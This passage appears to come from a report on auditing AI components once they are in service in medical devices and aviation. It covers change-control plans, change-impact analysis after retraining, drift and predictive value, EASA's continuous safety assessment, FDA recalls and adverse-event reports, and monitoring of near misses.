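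In a more recent research letter, Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found that most manufacturers do not use these plans, and called this a "missed opportunity" (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). That may be too harsh on the manufacturers. A plan covers only changes they can foresee when they apply, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that developers of innovative devices often cannot foresee them.

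In Europe, an update that counts as a significant change may require a new conformity assessment, and the same article says that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell devices with a model that never changes. The proposed reform would add change control plans to European device law. The EU AI Act already exempts changes from a new assessment if the manufacturer defined them during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* warns that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, so a manufacturer's plan could turn out not to cover an update.

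### Change-impact analysis in aviation

In aviation, developers freeze a model before installing it, and EASA's proposed rules would make every retrained version a controlled change. Developers carry out a change-impact analysis, listing the requirements, code, tests and other systems that a change could affect, and then renew the evidence for those.

Traceability lets developers of hand-written software identify the few items that a change affects. In the landing gear example, raising the alert height from 500 to 600 feet affects one requirement, one condition in the code and a few tests. Retraining a network can change every weight, and nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, so developers have to assume that any of the network's outputs may have changed.

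If the team retrained the helicopter weight network with the same design and compiler, its code and running time would stay the same, which would save some work. The weights file would get a new checksum. The team would have to repeat the accuracy test, the proof against overflow and the bit-for-bit comparison, because all three depend on the weights.

A new version can score better overall and still fail in situations the old one handled. Suppose the old version of a runway detector fails on 20 of 1,000 test pictures and the new one fails on 18, with only 8 failures in common. The new version has corrected 12 errors and introduced 10. An auditor should ask to see those 10 pictures, particularly if pilots have learned when to trust the old version.

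### Drift

A component can also become less reliable without any change to it. Suppose a test has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, and a clinic uses it on 1,000 people:

| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sick people flagged | 90 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy people flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of flagged people who are sick | 50% | 15.5% |

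The positive predictive value, in the last row, falls by more than two thirds even though the model, its sensitivity and its specificity have not changed. Specialists used to see one healthy person for every sick one, and now they see more than five healthy people for every sick one. Whether that is still acceptable depends on the problem definition.

This is one form of drift, a change in the conditions of use that makes the original evidence less relevant. Here the disease became rarer. In other cases the inputs change, for example when a scanner update makes images sharper, or the right answers change, for example when doctors adopt a new definition of a disease. When the inputs change, auditors mainly need to re-examine the model. When the definition changes, they also need to re-examine the choice of target variable.

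When the disease becomes rarer, the share of people flagged falls from 18 to 11.6 percent, which the clinic can see without knowing who is really sick. But the share flagged would also be 11.6 percent if the disease were as common as before and the test's sensitivity had fallen to 26 percent. To tell which has happened, someone has to examine a sample of patients independently, including some whom the test cleared.

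Retraining a system on recent data can make it worse if the system has influenced those data. If a sepsis alert prompts early treatment and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the record may look like a false alarm. A network trained on many such records would learn to stop alerting for patients like those it had helped. The records therefore have to show what the system advised and what the staff did.

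### EASA's continuous safety assessment

Aviation already has a procedure for faults that appear in service. Under European rules, the manufacturer collects and analyses fault reports, investigates possible unsafe conditions and reports them to EASA. If EASA confirms an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires a correction by a deadline.

For learned components, EASA adds what it calls continuous safety assessment. Before approval, the developer must decide which data the system will record in service and define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods that show whether the design assumptions still hold. The aim is to find declining performance before it causes an accident. EASA suggests repeating the original safety analysis with data from service to check whether the component still meets its safety objectives.

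In a hypothetical example, a runway detector's designers expect unfamiliar images on 0.5 percent of landings. They review the count after every 2,000 landings, so they expect 10 such cases in each period, and they investigate if there are 20 or more. If nothing has changed, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in 300 periods. A fleet of 50 aircraft making four landings a day each would complete a period in ten days. With a longer period, the designers could detect smaller changes, but more flights would take place before they noticed a large one.

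EASA leaves such thresholds to the developer and expects good practice to emerge from experience. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) likewise finds that practical guidance for systems in service is vague or relies on processes led by developers and operators. For now, an auditor can check that thresholds exist, that someone has justified them, and that someone has the authority to restrict or switch off the component when it crosses one.

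### Recalls and adverse-event reports

AI-enabled medical devices have been in service long enough for researchers to study their failures. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether recalls of FDA-cleared devices were associated with a lack of clinical validation and with publicly traded manufacturers. Of 950 devices, 60 had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The most common recorded cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, which could come from any of the three stages.

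A recall may only require the manufacturer to correct the software, not remove the product from the market. In their cohort study, Ren and colleagues found few AI-enabled devices formally withdrawn. The link they found between recalls and missing clinical studies can still help an auditor decide which devices to examine first. A recall also depends on somebody noticing the fault, so a low recall rate may mean either a safe product or poor monitoring.

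Adverse-event reports contain more detail about individual cases. David Lyell and colleagues (2023) reviewed 266 reports made to the FDA from 2015 to October 2021. They classified 93 percent as problems with the device and 7 percent as problems with its use, but the use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm. Problems with input data contributed to 82 percent of the events. An auditor who looked only at the network would have missed most of these causes.

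Many reports lack the detail for even this much analysis. In 2024, Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 were potentially related to the AI, and that 148 had too little information to tell. If a report does not show whether the learned component was involved, nobody can use it to determine which stage was at fault.

To trace a failure, an investigator needs the input, the software version, the output with its confidence level, the alert threshold, the user's response and the eventual diagnosis. With the input and the version, the investigator can run the case again. The threshold shows whether the developers set it too high or the network gave too low a probability. The user's response shows whether a correct alert had any effect. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will track adverse events for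 different updates, as well as wrong diagnoses that do not meet the criteria for an adverse event. Such tracking is especially important for missed cases, because another hospital may find a tumour years after the software missed it.

### Near misses

Monitoring near misses can reveal rare failures sooner than waiting for accidents. Suppose a fleet has one accident per million flight hours and 100 near misses for every accident. In 200,000 hours, it would expect 0.2 accidents and 20 near misses. If a new fault triples both rates, there is still a 55 percent chance of no accident in that time, but the expected number of near misses rises to 60, which would be hard to overlook. This method works only for faults that produce near misses before they produce accidents.

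Dietterich proposes counting near misses as well as anomalies. For known hazards, designers can put a safety margin around each dangerous state and install sensors that record when the system enters that margin. A car might log each time it brakes hard or comes within a set distance of another object.

Some near misses leave no such trace. In Dietterich's example, a car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian jumps out of the way, so the car measures a sufficient distance and records no problem. To recognise this near miss, the software has to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had kept walking. The theory of causality provides the mathematics for this estimate, but Dietterich says AI still needs methods for detecting such cases. The estimate also depends on a model of how pedestrians move, and that model may be a learned component that also needs an audit.

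Medicine has a simpler source of near misses in the cases where a doctor corrects the software. Only 4 percent of the events that Lyell and colleagues reviewed were near misses, but that probably reflects what people report more than how often near misses happen. A hospital could log every disagreement automatically and have a second doctor review a sample. This would not work for a device like IDx-DR, which gives its result without a doctor. The clinic would have to send some of the patients the device cleared to a specialist anyway.

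Near misses are useful only if someone can act on them. Dietterich wants developers to keep the design process "on standby" so they can resume it when a new hazard appears. This requires the manufacturer to keep the training data, the tools, and people who understand both for as long as the product is in use. An auditor can test this by asking the team to rebuild the approved version from its records and retrain it with one additional hazard, without releasing the result.
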